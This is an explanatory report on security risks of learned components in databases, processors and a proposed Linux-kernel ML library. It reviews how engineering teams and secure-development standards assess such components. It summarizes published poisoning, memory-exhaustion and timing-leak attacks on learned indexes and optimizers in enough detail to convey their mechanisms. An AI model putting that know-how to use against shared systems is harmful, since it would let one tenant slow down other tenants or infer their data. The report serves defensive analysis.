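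A prefetcher loads data into the cache before a program requests it. A data-dependent prefetcher uses values already in memory to choose what to load, so if one of those values is secret, the contents of the cache may depend on it. In its guidance on data-dependent prefetchers, Intel acknowledges that an attacker may be able to infer data this way, and states that its processors automatically restrict the prefetchers and let software disable them. Outside researchers have continued to study the risk, and *Peek a Walk* includes a case study on increasing the leakage through Intel's prefetcher.

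Both companies documented these risks without waiting for a known attack. Intel states that it knows of no practical exploit of a related type of misprediction against operating systems, or against applications that do not depend on a programming language to isolate untrusted code. Both documents are the vendors' own assessments, and not knowing of an exploit does not show that none exists, but the documents give outsiders specific claims to check.

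### How likely are attacks on learned components?

Apruzzese and colleagues began their study after a 2022 research seminar where participants from industry said that "real attackers guess". Gradient-based attacks, the standard research method, calculate how each small change to an input would affect the model's output. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone outside research uses such attacks.

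A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a phishing detector that used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages. The vast majority of these looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that were decades old. The data could not show how often the detector was wrong with high confidence, which is what a skilled attacker would want. In their conclusion, the researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

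Their explanation is that attackers take the route to a goal that needs the fewest resources, which often does not involve attacking the model. They also argue that researchers measure these resources badly, because they count requests and leave out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 requests but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network intrusion detectors, which do not expose their gradients or respond to outsiders' queries. However, it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real attacks, so it adds no independent evidence.

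The economic argument, that attackers have easier methods, is at least as strong for databases. A tenant who is allowed to submit any query can request every combination of rows from three tables, which is a trillion combinations if each table has 10,000 rows. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, whereas several of the published poisoning attacks assume that the attacker knows every legitimate key. Schuster and colleagues, who consider the threat serious, also point out that an attacker cannot simply supply false run times to a component that learns from its own measurements.

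Most of these objections concern availability, and even there they have limits. Crosby and Wallach noted that a simple flood of about 400 kilobits a second could overwhelm Bro. Their collision attack still mattered because it needed only 16 kilobits a second, which a traffic limit would be less likely to stop. Likewise, a database can cap the time or memory one query uses, which stops the trillion-row request. A few hundred insertions into ALEX might pass such a cap, since each looks harmless and the memory belongs to the shared index. Their success would depend on how the provider counts and limits shared memory.

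Attackers do not always need inside knowledge. The attacker in Schuster and colleagues' main scenario is an ordinary user who sends requests while others use the same system, and whose access rights work as intended. In Jue's tests on ALEX, random insertions often did as much damage as targeted ones. Crosby and Wallach argue that defenders must assume the attacker has the source code, which anyone can get for an open-source database.

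Leakage is a stronger reason for concern than slowdown, because slowing a database down does not reveal what a competitor stores in it. An attacker could also get that information by stealing a password or bribing an employee. In the hospital example, an employee who wants to know what a colleague searched for might find it easier to look at the colleague's screen. But these methods depend on somebody else's mistake or dishonesty, and the attacker risks being discovered. Two companies that share a cloud database may have no easy access to each other's staff, but either can time its own queries all day. A timing attack is therefore most plausible where tenants are strangers, the data is valuable and the learned component is shared.

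The available evidence does not support a numerical estimate of how likely such attacks are. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include the resources an attacker needs, including human effort. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common, but they do not recommend ignoring unlikely attacks.

### How far the older cases carry over

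The memory attack on ALEX is the closest match to the hash-collision attacks. Both exploit fixed rules in code shared by every installation, so an attacker can prepare the input in advance. Attacks that depend on the fitted model are harder to prepare. The best poisoning keys for a PGM-index depend on the keys already in it, and a timing attack on Bao depends on the queries Bao has recently learned from.

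Learned indexes are also usually less exposed than the vulnerable web servers of 2011, to which anyone on the internet could send a form. Attacking a learned index usually requires permission to insert or look up records, so there are fewer potential attackers and they are easier to identify. A web application that lets visitors choose the keys under which their data is stored would remove much of that protection.

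The hash-table repair, randomizing the hash function, does not transfer directly to learned indexes. It works because a hash table does not need to keep its keys in order, whereas a learned index needs that order to find all the records between two values. Scrambling the keys at random would hide the pattern the attacker exploits, but the index would lose both that pattern and the original order.

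The processor predictors resemble shared learned components more closely, particularly in how they leak. Their main defence is to erase what the predictor has learned when the processor switches from one program to another. This requires the processor to detect the switch and to work well enough after the erasure. A shared query optimizer may have no such switch between users, because it serves many at once. Erasing its model after every query would also remove the learning that makes it useful.

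AMD's distinction between hardware and software isolation is also relevant to databases. AMD considers separate address spaces safe from its predictor's bad predictions, and sees the main risk in programs that rely on software alone to isolate untrusted code within them. Many databases serve all their users from shared components and rely on software permissions to keep those users apart. The comparison is imperfect because users who submit queries have less freedom than code in a browser sandbox. But the hardware protections AMD describes do not stop one database user from influencing a model that also serves another.

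The hash-table timeline is also a reason not to read much into the lack of known attacks. Eight years passed between Crosby and Wallach's paper and the patches of 2011. The first poisoning study of learned indexes appeared in 2020, and few systems have used such indexes in production since then, so attackers have had little to gain from attacking them.

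## How do engineering teams assess learned components today?

Teams that build learned components test them mainly for speed and reliability, and they describe these tests in some detail in their designs and deployment reports. The published attacks on learned databases, however, came from other researchers, often two or three years after the design. Companies may also run security reviews that they never publish.

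### What published designs analyse

The table below covers six designs, chosen as illustrations. For each, it compares the built-in limits or checks with the first of the attacks described earlier that worked against the design.

| Design | Year | Limit or check in the design | First attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked index (Kraska and colleagues) | 2017 | Search range set by the model's largest errors, valid until the data changes | Poisoning, 2020 |
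| ALEX | 2019 | No worst-case guarantee | Memory exhaustion, 2022 |
| PGM-index | 2020 | Worst-case bounds | Timing attack on other users' keys, 2022 |
| Bao | 2020 | Every available plan returns the correct result | Timing attack on past queries, 2022 |
| QO-Advisor (Microsoft) | 2022 | Cost check, test runs and a second model that rejects risky changes | None |
| Machine-learning library for the Linux kernel | 2026 | An emergency mode that ignores the model | None; early prototype |

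Schuster and colleagues conclude that designers of learned systems often analyse robustness guarantees clearly but never analyse information flows. The sample only partly supports the claim about robustness, since the PGM-index has strong bounds, the stacked index has a limited one and ALEX has none. Six designs are too few to test the claim that designers never analyse information flows. Schuster and colleagues also carried out three of the four attacks in the table, so the sample is not independent of their work.

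Habit probably explains some of the difference. Researchers who publish a new index normally state how its running time grows with the amount of data, and reviewers expect this, but there is no similar custom of listing what one user could learn about another.

Even a proven bound may allow some operations to be very slow. The PGM-index's guarantees are amortized, which means they limit the average time per operation over a long series. If 999 insertions take one unit of time each and the next takes 1,000 because it triggers a rebuild, the average is about two units, but one user waits 1,000. If other users' insertions brought the rebuild closer, that user can also infer something about their activity from the delay.

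A conventional audit of permissions would not find such leaks either. Schuster and colleagues point out that production databases have flexible controls on who may read which records, yet all users share the index, the query optimizer and the configuration settings. An auditor in the hospital example could confirm that every permission works as intended and still miss the information that leaks through Bao's run times.

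Designers can analyse information flows when they decide to, as AMD did for its store-forwarding predictor. None of the attacks on Bao, ALEX or the PGM-index depended on carelessness by the usual standards of database research, but a similar analysis would have given the designers a reason to examine shared use.

### What production teams check

QO-Advisor is the best-documented case. Its pipeline recompiles a job with the proposed change, compares the estimated costs, test-runs some of the remaining candidates and uses a second model to reject those that seem likely to slow the job down. All these checks compare the new plan with the old one to protect customers from slower jobs, the failure that QO-Advisor's operators have most reason to expect.

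Operators of large services have other ways to catch bad changes, most of which predate machine learning. Before release, a team can replay a trace (a recording of real requests) and compare the new version's results and speed with the old one's. It can then roll out the new version in stages, starting with a few machines. Once the new version is in service, engineers monitor delays, errors and memory use, and set limits on how slow the service may become. If the component breaks those limits, a conventional algorithm takes over as a fallback.

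These methods are good at finding accidental failures. Replaying a trace shows whether a model can handle last month's workload, and a staged rollout confines an unexpected problem to a few machines. The same methods would also reveal some weaknesses that attackers could exploit. For instance, a load test that inserts many random keys could reveal the slowdown that Jue measured in ALEX, even if the engineers who wrote the test weren't thinking about attacks.

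### Why tests for accidents can miss an attack

A recording of ordinary use can easily miss a rare worst case. Suppose that one request in 100 million happens to trigger a component's worst case. If requests are independent, the chance that a trace of 10 million requests contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or just under 10%. The team would probably see a clean test and conclude, correctly, that customers will rarely meet the problem. An attacker who has worked out the triggering request can send it a thousand times a second.

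Staged rollout has a different weakness, because a learned component can change after its release. If the component retrains every hour, users will soon have a different model from the one the team watched closely on a few machines. An attacker who supplies poisoned data can wait until the rollout is complete. A team could treat every retraining as a new release, and QO-Advisor's daily cycle comes close to this. That would not work for a component that updates itself after each request, because there would be no time to check each update.

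Service-level limits usually apply to the whole service, and an average or percentile can hide a large effect on one tenant. For example, if a provider promises that 99% of requests will finish within 10 milliseconds, 10,000 requests can be late in an hour with one million requests. A tenant who sends 5,000 requests in that hour could have all of them arrive late without the provider breaking its promise. Separate figures for each tenant would show the problem, but not who caused it.

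Monitoring helps less against faster attacks. Schuster and colleagues crashed ALEX within seconds on a machine with 16 GB of memory and in about ten minutes on a server with 512 GB. An engineer can't respond to an alarm within seconds, but ten minutes might be enough if they can tell which tenant's insertions are responsible and block them. Restarting the index alone doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can send the same keys again.

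A fallback limits the damage if it takes over in time and the server has enough memory for it. If a learned index needs less memory than a B-tree, an operator might use the savings to put more data on each server, but the server may then have too little memory left to build a fallback B-tree in an emergency. An attacker who can trigger the fallback at will can also make the provider pay for a model it rarely uses.

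Leaks are even harder to catch with these methods, because every answer is correct, every query finishes within its limit and memory use stays normal. Schuster and colleagues observe that Bao leaks information because it succeeds in making previously seen queries faster, and the attacker measures the speedup. A performance test would record the same speedup as a good result. To find the leak, the tester has to run the experiment with and without the victim's query and check whether another user can tell the difference.

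### A proposal to put machine learning in the Linux kernel

A public review can show what experienced engineers ask when someone proposes a learned component. Linux developers use open mailing lists to review changes to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, storage and processors for every other program. On 6 February 2026, Viacheslav Dubeyko (2026) of IBM posted *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel*, a set of four patches with 2,437 added lines. He marked it as a request for comments, the usual label for an early idea, and suggested it as a topic for a summit of storage and memory developers.

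Models normally need floating-point arithmetic, which kernel code cannot use directly, and training inside the kernel could slow the whole machine. Dubeyko therefore wants to run the model in user space, where ordinary programs run. A small piece of kernel code, which he calls a proxy, would send the model data and receive its recommendations. The kernel would measure how well each recommendation worked and send back the result, so the model could keep learning while in use.

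The proxy would have four modes:

| Mode | How the kernel uses the model |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Ignores it, because the load is very high or the recommendations are useless |
| Learning | Tries its recommendations on some operations to see how good they are |
| Collaboration | Uses its recommendations for half of all operations |
| Recommendation | Relies on it, once it does better than the hand-written algorithm |

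This plan addresses accidental failure. The kernel would give the model more influence as its results improve and take it away when they get worse. But this would also give an attacker an incentive to supply helpful data at first, since a model that has learned from such data for a week would control more decisions than a new one.

The first replies asked for evidence that the library was useful. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, asked for documentation and a real user of the library. Dubeyko answered that he would write the documentation after trying the library on a real task. So far, he had only a simple test driver that generated random numbers. Barry Song asked whether any such arrangement had measurably outperformed well-designed kernel algorithms. Dubeyko gave no measured example but named two tasks he planned to try next: cleaning up storage in certain file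 systems, and extending DAMON, a kernel tool that monitors how programs use memory.

Chris Mason, a longtime kernel developer, thought the proposal was "reinventing BPF". BPF lets developers load small programs into a running kernel, which checks them before they run. Mason, who said he had read the description but not the code, estimated BPF could already provide 99% of what Dubeyko wanted. Before discussing the topic at the summit, he wanted to see extensive data about some part of the kernel, a working prototype that made better decisions than the kernel does, and an account of the changes needed to support it. He had given similar feedback at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers. Slides from the conference, *ML applications in Linux kernel* (2025), already show DAMON exchanging data with a model in user space.

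### The deadlock that Kara described

Jan Kara of SUSE, a Linux company, raised the most detailed technical objection. It concerned garbage collection in log-structured file systems, the first of Dubeyko's planned tasks. These file systems write each new version of data to a fresh place instead of overwriting the old version, which becomes waste. Storage is divided into large segments, and a garbage collector reclaims a segment by copying out the blocks that are still valid.

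The collector's workload depends heavily on which segments it cleans. If a segment of 100 blocks has 10 valid blocks, the collector copies 10 blocks and gains 90 free ones. If the segment has 90 valid blocks, the collector copies 90 and gains only 10. To gain 90 free blocks from such segments, it would have to clean nine of them and copy 810 blocks, which is 81 times as much copying. Dubeyko wants a model to find the segments that take the least work to clean.

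Kara traced what could happen when memory fills up with data that the system has not yet saved:

saving data → finding free space → garbage collection → the model's decision.

If the program that runs the model changes data that the system must also save, the kernel may make the program wait until some data has been saved. But saving cannot continue until the model returns a decision, so each waits for the other forever, which is a deadlock. Kara added that he had seen such deadlocks in practice whenever the kernel depended on a user-space program to make progress.

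Dubeyko replied that garbage collection usually runs in the background, separately from ordinary writing. The model would only suggest a segment, and the file system would check that its blocks were still valid before moving them. Because of that check, a bad suggestion should waste time but not damage files.

Kara agreed that background work was the easy case. He was concerned about a nearly full file system under such heavy load that all writing stops until the collector frees some space. Asking a user-space program for a decision at that point would probably cause a deadlock. The kernel would need its own fallback and reliable rules for when to use it, which he expected to be complicated. Dubeyko's emergency mode is meant for this situation, but the proposal does not give exact rules for entering it.

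Kara was describing an accident, but an attacker could try to create the same conditions. A tenant with permission to write files could fill the disk, leave many segments partly valid and then write as fast as the system allows. Limits on disk space and write speed would make this harder. The fallback Kara asked for would protect against both the accident and the attack if its trigger does not depend on information the attacker can distort.

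### Did anyone ask about attackers?

In sixteen messages from these discussions, dated 6 to 12 February, only Kara mentioned security. He wrote that having the kernel ask user space for help is "painful, prone to deadlocks, security issues etc." unless the task is very restricted and well defined. He did not say which security issues he meant, and in later messages he expanded on deadlocks. Dubeyko answered that the model recommends and the kernel decides how and when to act, but he did not address security directly. No one discussed a hostile process or poisoned training data in the sixteen messages.

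The proxy would publish data about the kernel's internal state to a program outside the kernel, which could store the data permanently. For DAMON, the data would describe how other programs use memory, the kind of information that cache attacks try to recover. A reviewer would need to know which programs may read the data and whether it mixes several users' activity.

File permissions could keep ordinary users away from the interface, but those users would still influence the model through normal work, because every file they write or delete changes the segments it learns from. On a shared file system, one tenant might be able to train the model to choose segments that take a lot of work to clean, slowing the system for everyone. Nobody has tested such an attack on Dubeyko's library, which has no working garbage collector yet.

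The best defence of the reviewers is that the library was at such an early stage. It would have been odd to demand a full security analysis of a library with no purpose, and a later version may well receive one. On LWN.net, a news site about Linux, RazeLighter777 (2026) complained in *Shouldn't this be in userspace?* that the patches came without tests and that no part of the kernel yet supplied data to the library. Another reader in the thread made a similar defence, replying that there was nothing to test because the code did nothing yet.

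But some decisions with security consequences come early. If several parts of the kernel adopt a common interface for exporting data and accepting recommendations, that interface will be harder to restrict later. This is the usual argument for threat modelling during design, and it is stronger for an interface that its author wants to make generic. Mason and Kara demanded one specific, limited use, which would have made an attacker's options easier to list, though neither gave that as a reason.

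SeongJae Park, a DAMON developer, offered to help, and Dubeyko said he would start on the DAMON extension. He told Kara that he would either "have something real" or fail. In March, he described the same design in a three-page paper, also called *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (2026). The garbage collector and the DAMON extension were still future work. The paper contains no threat model and mentions data privacy only as a concern raised by an earlier survey. Some of the research it cites uses machine learning to improve security, such as by detecting ransomware from inside the kernel, which is different from protecting the model against attack.

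### Why kernel developers distrust learned policies

The developers in this discussion doubted that a generic library was necessary, wanted proof of better performance and worried about a kernel that cannot continue without an outside program. They did not object to machine learning itself. Kara was content for Dubeyko to use it for garbage collection in his own file system, and Song offered to look at a prototype.

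LWN's readers, who may not be kernel developers, expressed a more general distrust. Alterego (2026), in *My calendar must be wrong*, accepted that the kernel might collect data for a model but did not want the model to make decisions: "I want a perfectly known worst case scenario." The comment began with the mistakes of large language models, and others pointed out that the proposal was about much smaller models that adjust settings. The demand for a known worst case applies to those models too. One reply held that any fitted model will sometimes be wrong, so the software using it must check its results, usually against another source. Another reader thought that learned policies were suitable where the kernel already relies on rules of thumb, but that they would make failures even harder to explain.

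The rules that learned components would replace are not always well founded. One supporter of automatic tuning recalled a kernel setting whose author had chosen it by repeatedly opening the office suite LibreOffice. A reviewer can at least read such a setting, ask where it came from and work out what happens at the extremes. A fitted model may perform better on average but give the reviewer less to inspect.

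These concerns would help against some of the published attacks. A reviewer who insisted on a known worst case would have questioned ALEX's memory use before anyone attacked it. The same reviewer might have approved the PGM-index, which has good worst-case bounds but still leaks information. Engineers who distrust unpredictable behaviour ask how slow a component can become, but they may not ask what an attacker could learn from its speed.

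### What machine-learning practitioners report

Interviews and surveys offer some explanations for the missing security analysis, although most of them are several years old. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) reports interviews with 28 organizations about how they protect their machine-learning systems, and 25 said they lacked the right tools. It also compares the answers with ordinary secure software development and identifies gaps for both the engineers who build models and the staff who respond to incidents.

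In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues surveyed 83 practitioners about their awareness of security and privacy for *"I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems"*, whose title quotes a participant. A year later, Bieringer and colleagues reported interviews with 15 practitioners, who were also asked to draw their systems, in *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Participants often confused attacks on the model with ordinary security problems, such as stolen passwords. They also thought about security across a whole workflow, whereas most academic studies look at a single model. That wider view suits learned systems because the harm depends on what the surrounding software does with a prediction.

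For a 2023 study, Mink and colleagues asked 21 data scientists and data engineers why companies do not use defences against attacks on models. The answers pointed to a lack of training and institutional motivation, difficulty in judging the risk, and organizations that reward other goals. The study's title, *"Security Is Not My Field, I'm a Stats Major"*, comes from a participant.

Survey evidence also gives some support to the view that researchers exaggerate the threat. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners about how their organizations use AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind well-known attacks. All the kinds of attack it considered could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they really would. Some of the index-poisoning studies make the same assumption.

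These studies rarely sampled the engineers who build databases, schedulers or kernels, so their percentages cannot be applied to them. Systems engineers have decades of experience with overload and timing attacks, and many will know the history of hash collisions, but they may know less about data poisoning. A data scientist may understand how to poison a model but not know that several tenants share the index it serves.

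Divided expertise is therefore a plausible cause in both groups, and learned systems add to the problem by dividing responsibility too. The database team may own the index, another team the training pipeline, and a security team the access permissions. Schuster and colleagues warn that it is often unclear where the model ends and the rest of the system begins, and that learned components can affect one another. They give the example of a program that uses both a learned database index and a learned memory allocator. Each team could test its own component thoroughly without examining how one model's behaviour changes the data that the other learns from.

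## Where do secure-development standards miss learned components?

A secure-development process should catch this kind of oversight, because it makes a team describe the whole product and have someone else check it. Two published processes show how well that works for learned components. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Microsoft publishes the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) and requires all its development teams to follow it.

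NIST is revising the SSDF. The draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), adds practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates but otherwise leaves the tasks almost unchanged. NIST planned to finish the revision by 31 March 2026. On 13 April, the project's web page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed version 1.1, from 2022, as the final version.

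Neither process excludes learned components. Booth and colleagues intend the SSDF for any type of software, and they describe results without prescribing methods. They list "incorrect trust assumptions" and "outdated risk analysis" alongside coding errors as causes of vulnerabilities. Both can apply to a shared index, because its designers may wrongly assume that tenants who cannot read each other's records cannot learn anything about them, and a risk analysis can go out of date when the model retrains. The gaps are in the individual steps, which mostly direct reviewers towards code and permissions.

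### Requirements

Under SSDF task PO.1.2, an organization documents the security requirements for its software and keeps them up to date. Microsoft's teams base theirs on the type of data, known threats, regulations and earlier incidents.

This step works for a learned component if somebody writes the right requirement. A rule barring ordinary hospital staff from reading the query log would not stop the leak through Bao's run times. The database team would need a requirement about influence, such as that one user's queries must not measurably change how long another user's queries take. This may be too strict for a busy database, but writing it down would at least make the team decide how much influence to accept. None of the examples under PO.1.2 is a requirement about influence.

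Booth and colleagues also let each organization define "sensitive data". A team that counts only stored records as sensitive has no reason to protect the spacing between keys, which the timing attack on the PGM-index reveals.

The draft suggests reviewing the requirements at least once a year, and sooner after a major vulnerability, a major incident or a new requirement. Neither retraining nor letting several tenants share a component that used to serve one would trigger a review. However, the draft also recommends a fresh review when a team starts to use a third-party component in a substantially different way, and a team could apply that rule to its own models.

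### Threat modelling

SSDF task PW.1.1 calls for threat modelling or a similar method, and Microsoft's teams do it with data-flow diagrams. A basic diagram has four elements: external entities (such as users), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*). Analysts then check each element against a list of threats, most commonly Microsoft's STRIDE, which is named after the initials of its six categories. STRIDE links each type of element to the threats analysts should consider there, such as information disclosure for a data store.

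A simple diagram of the hospital's database would show staff sending queries to a process, which reads a store of records and returns results. That is accurate, but it omits the path behind the Bao attack:

colleague's query → recorded run time → retraining → model → plan for the employee's query → employee's waiting time.

Most of this path is easy to draw, with retraining as a process and the recorded run times and the model as data stores. A team could still leave them out, because people naturally follow one request from arrival to answer, and this path starts with one person's request and ends with another's. The last step is harder to draw because it is a delay. Microsoft's diagrams show the main data flows with their data types, ports and protocols, and the delay changes none of the data in the employee's result.

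The STRIDE categories cause fewer problems than the diagram:

| STRIDE category | Usual question | Attacks on learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pose as another user? | Attackers can use their own accounts |
| Tampering | Can someone change data without permission? | Poisoning changes the model through permitted requests |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny having done something? | Logs may name the sender, but the requests look ordinary |
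| Information disclosure | Can someone learn what they should not? | Fits the timing attacks on Bao and the PGM-index |
| Denial of service | Can someone make the system unusable? | Fits the memory attack on ALEX |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone gain extra rights? | The published attacks do not need extra rights |

An analyst may overlook poisoning and mark the model as safe from tampering because only the training process has permission to write to it. But every tenant whose requests reach that process can still change the model.

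Microsoft requires teams to update threat models as the software changes. In a joint guide to assessing software security, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode, an industry group, recommend maintaining the threat model as the software "and its use" change, according to Help Net Security's *How Secure by Design helps developers build secure software* (2026). Including use matters because a learned component can behave differently when only its use has changed.

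STRIDE has known weaknesses even for conventional software. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study by Scandariato and others that found STRIDE fairly time-consuming and likely to miss threats. They also cite more recent work that found written descriptions of a system were sometimes more useful than diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete.

Several researchers have adapted threat modelling to AI. In June 2025, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues screened 337 papers and selected eight. Four of these address traditional machine learning, which has more in common with learned indexes than chatbots do. Mauri and Damiani, for example, extended STRIDE to cover assets from data collection, training and deployment.

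In their own case study, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods for generative AI to a system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They analyzed only the processes that use AI and the data flowing in and out of them. This boundary is sensible for finding malicious prompts, but it would not suit Bao because it would include the plan the model chooses and leave out its execution, where the revealing delay occurs.

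### Design review and code review

In an SSDF design review (Booth et al., PW.2.1), a qualified person who did not work on the design checks it against the requirements and the identified risks. Automated checks can supplement or replace this person. An independent reviewer is as useful for a learned component as for any other. But if both the requirements and the threat model omit the path through the learned model, the reviewer has to notice the omission unaided. The SSDF suggests checking whether the risk models are adequate, but it lets organizations define "qualified", so a team could appoint a database expert who has never considered data poisoning.

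Code review has a more basic limit, because SSDF practice PW.7 applies to "human-readable code", which includes source code, scripts and anything else the organization considers readable. In the ten-key example, the refitted line consists of two numbers, 0.126 and 1.10. Anyone can read them, but a reviewer can't tell from them that the index now misplaces key 10 or that another tenant's insertions are the reason. To find that out, the reviewer has to run the model on the keys. A reader can learn even less from the parameters of a neural network such as Bao's, which has far more of them.

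A code review can still examine the conventional code around the model, including ALEX's rules for splitting nodes. It is less likely to find the leak from the PGM-index, because the leak doesn't depend on a coding error.

In an announcement about extending the SDL to AI, Microsoft (2026) wants training data and model weights protected to the same degree as source code. In its example, an attacker poisons a login system's training data so that the model learns to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as a skeleton key.

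Protecting source code largely means restricting who may change it. SSDF task PS.1.1 limits access to code and configuration to authorized people, tools and services. A team could store QO-Advisor's models under the same restriction, because an offline pipeline produces them once a day. The restriction protects a self-updating index less, because tenants must be able to insert records and every insertion may alter the model. Input validation, which Booth and colleagues list among secure coding practices, does not solve the problem either, because the malicious keys in the poisoning studies are valid.

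### Testing and release

For security testing (PW.8), Booth and colleagues suggest fuzz testing, tests of what happens when something fails, and penetration tests if the organization has the resources. Microsoft describes fuzz testing as using malformed and unexpected data to look for vulnerabilities and check error handling. The keys that crash ALEX are well formed, and the damage comes from their combined effect. A test that sends strange input and checks for an error message could easily miss this problem.

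The SSDF's suggestion to add a test for each previously reported vulnerability also applies directly to learned components. A team that adopts a learned index could replay the insertions from published attacks before each release.

The draft's new practice for updates, PS.4, combines thorough testing with staged release and a way to go back to an earlier version. Microsoft releases each build (a compiled version of the software) in four rings: first to the responsible team, then to all Microsoft employees, then to users who have opted for early releases, and finally to everyone else. A build stays in each of the first three rings for several days, including periods of high load.

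The approval applies to the build, so it effectively stops covering the model after the first retraining. If the model retrains every hour and the build takes two weeks to pass through the deployment rings, the model will retrain 336 times during the rollout. The SSDF and the SDL do not prevent a team from treating each retraining as a release, but neither specifies when a team should do so.

Going back to an earlier version is harder too. If the operator of the ten-key index suspects an attack and restores the old line, the four inserted keys will still be in the table, so the largest error will be bigger than with the refitted line. The operator would also have to remove those keys, which might be a customer's genuine records.

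With Bao, the operator could restore yesterday's network, but if the harmful queries are still in the recent history, the next retraining will use them again. A reliable rollback therefore has to cover the training data as well as the model. SSDF practice PS.3 already recommends archiving each release with its supporting data, and an organization could extend this to models. The archive would contain tenants' past requests, which also need protection.

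### Does AI-specific guidance fill the gaps?

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues adapted the SSDF to AI in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A). Dual-use foundation models are large, general models that people could also use to cause serious harm. Neither that term nor "generative AI" describes a simple linear model used in an index.

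NIST SP 800-218A covers more than its title suggests. Slides from the Printer Working Group, an association of printer companies, summarize it as covering data collection, training, evaluation and the integration of AI models into other software (*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2024). A database team could borrow its task PW.3.1, which calls for checking training data for signs of poisoning. However, an unofficial online summary, also titled *NIST SP 800-218A*, places deployment and operation outside the scope. If that is right, the standard would stop covering a component that learns in service at the point when attackers gain access to it.

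NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) fits better. It classifies attacks on predictive as well as generative AI, and a learned index predicts positions. The timing attack on the PGM-index resembles what NIST calls property inference, in which an attacker learns general facts about the training data. NIST also recognizes attacks that use queries to waste a model's time or energy. But AI 100-2 provides a shared vocabulary and sets no requirements for a team to comply with.

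The same is true of ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI from the non-profit MITRE. One technique is to reach a model indirectly by using a product that contains it, as a database tenant can. Others include poisoning training data and overloading an AI service.

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) lists data poisoning, denial of service and disclosure of sensitive data among its risks. The first two apply to learned components with little adjustment. The third needs more adjustment, because Google focuses mainly on sensitive data in a model's output, and a tenant never sees a query optimizer's output.

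ETSI, a European standards organization, has the clearest rule about retraining. Its baseline security requirements for AI, published in 2025 as TS 104 223 and later as the European standard EN 304 223, require developers to treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and test its security again. The rule would fix the lapsed approval if an hourly refit counted as a major update. A single refit would probably seem minor, but hundreds of small refits can change a model as much as one large update.

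Documents from 2026 mostly address newer kinds of AI. Microsoft lists model updates among the ways harmful input can enter a system, and warns that they come faster than traditional reviews can handle. It names six areas for new guidance, including threat modelling, model release and shutdown mechanisms. But it mostly discusses prompts, plugins and software agents, and promises the detailed guidance for later.

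In July, CIS and SAFECode (2026) announced an updated edition of their guide. Much of the new material is about using AI to write software or find vulnerabilities, though the guide also covers applications that include AI.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to a complete process in *SecMLOps*. They apply STRIDE to each phase of running a machine-learning system and divide the work among eight roles, from business stakeholder to specialist in machine-learning security. Their case study is a pedestrian detector, whose prediction is the product. A database team that fits a few lines to its keys may have no data scientist, let alone a specialist in machine-learning security.

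| Guidance | Does a small model in a database fall within it? | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | Not by its title, but a team could borrow from it | PW.3.1: check training data for poisoning |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Yes, as predictive AI | Attack categories only |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes, through indirect access | Attack techniques only |
| Google SAIF | Probably | Risks of data poisoning and denial of service |
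| ETSI EN 304 223 | Probably, if the team regards it as an AI system | New security tests after a major update |
| Microsoft's SDL for AI | In principle | Threat modelling and release of models; details to follow |
| CIS and SAFECode | Yes, as ordinary software | Same practices as the SSDF |

A team will consult these documents only if it thinks of its component as AI. The engineers may call it an index or a tuning feature, and the team may answer "no" when asked on a security questionnaire whether the product "uses AI".

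### Radio networks as a counterexample

The O-RAN Alliance has already applied threat analysis to machine learning in infrastructure. Its members, mostly mobile operators and their suppliers, write specifications for radio networks that combine equipment from several companies. Controllers in these networks run applications that may use models to direct traffic or allocate radio capacity. One type of controller acts within 10 milliseconds to one second. Phone users never see the models' predictions, so the models are learned components in the same sense as a learned query optimizer.

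The alliance's security group publishes a threat analysis of the whole architecture that lists poisoned training data and altered models as threats. The alliance's description of its machine-learning workflow also excludes completely untrained models from the network. Even a model that will keep learning in service must first be trained and tested.

The alliance's analysis shows that some organisations do analyse such threats, and it suggests that existing methods can handle internal models. However, the alliance had the advantage of an architecture made of separate parts with published interfaces, so many of the data flows were documented before the security analysis began. A learned index inside a database usually has no interface that another company needs to understand. The analysis also doesn't show that suppliers test for the threats it identifies, and a threat model of one architecture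 is little help in assessing the risks when two tenants share a database.

### Would a weakness receive a CVE identifier?

A CVE identifier is a public number for a particular vulnerability, which lets vendors, customers and security tools refer to the same problem. Software vendors and other authorized organizations assign the numbers. Under the CVE Program's rules, a vulnerability is broadly a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Assigners should not decide whether to assign a number based on the type of technology alone, and the rules include machine learning as an example.

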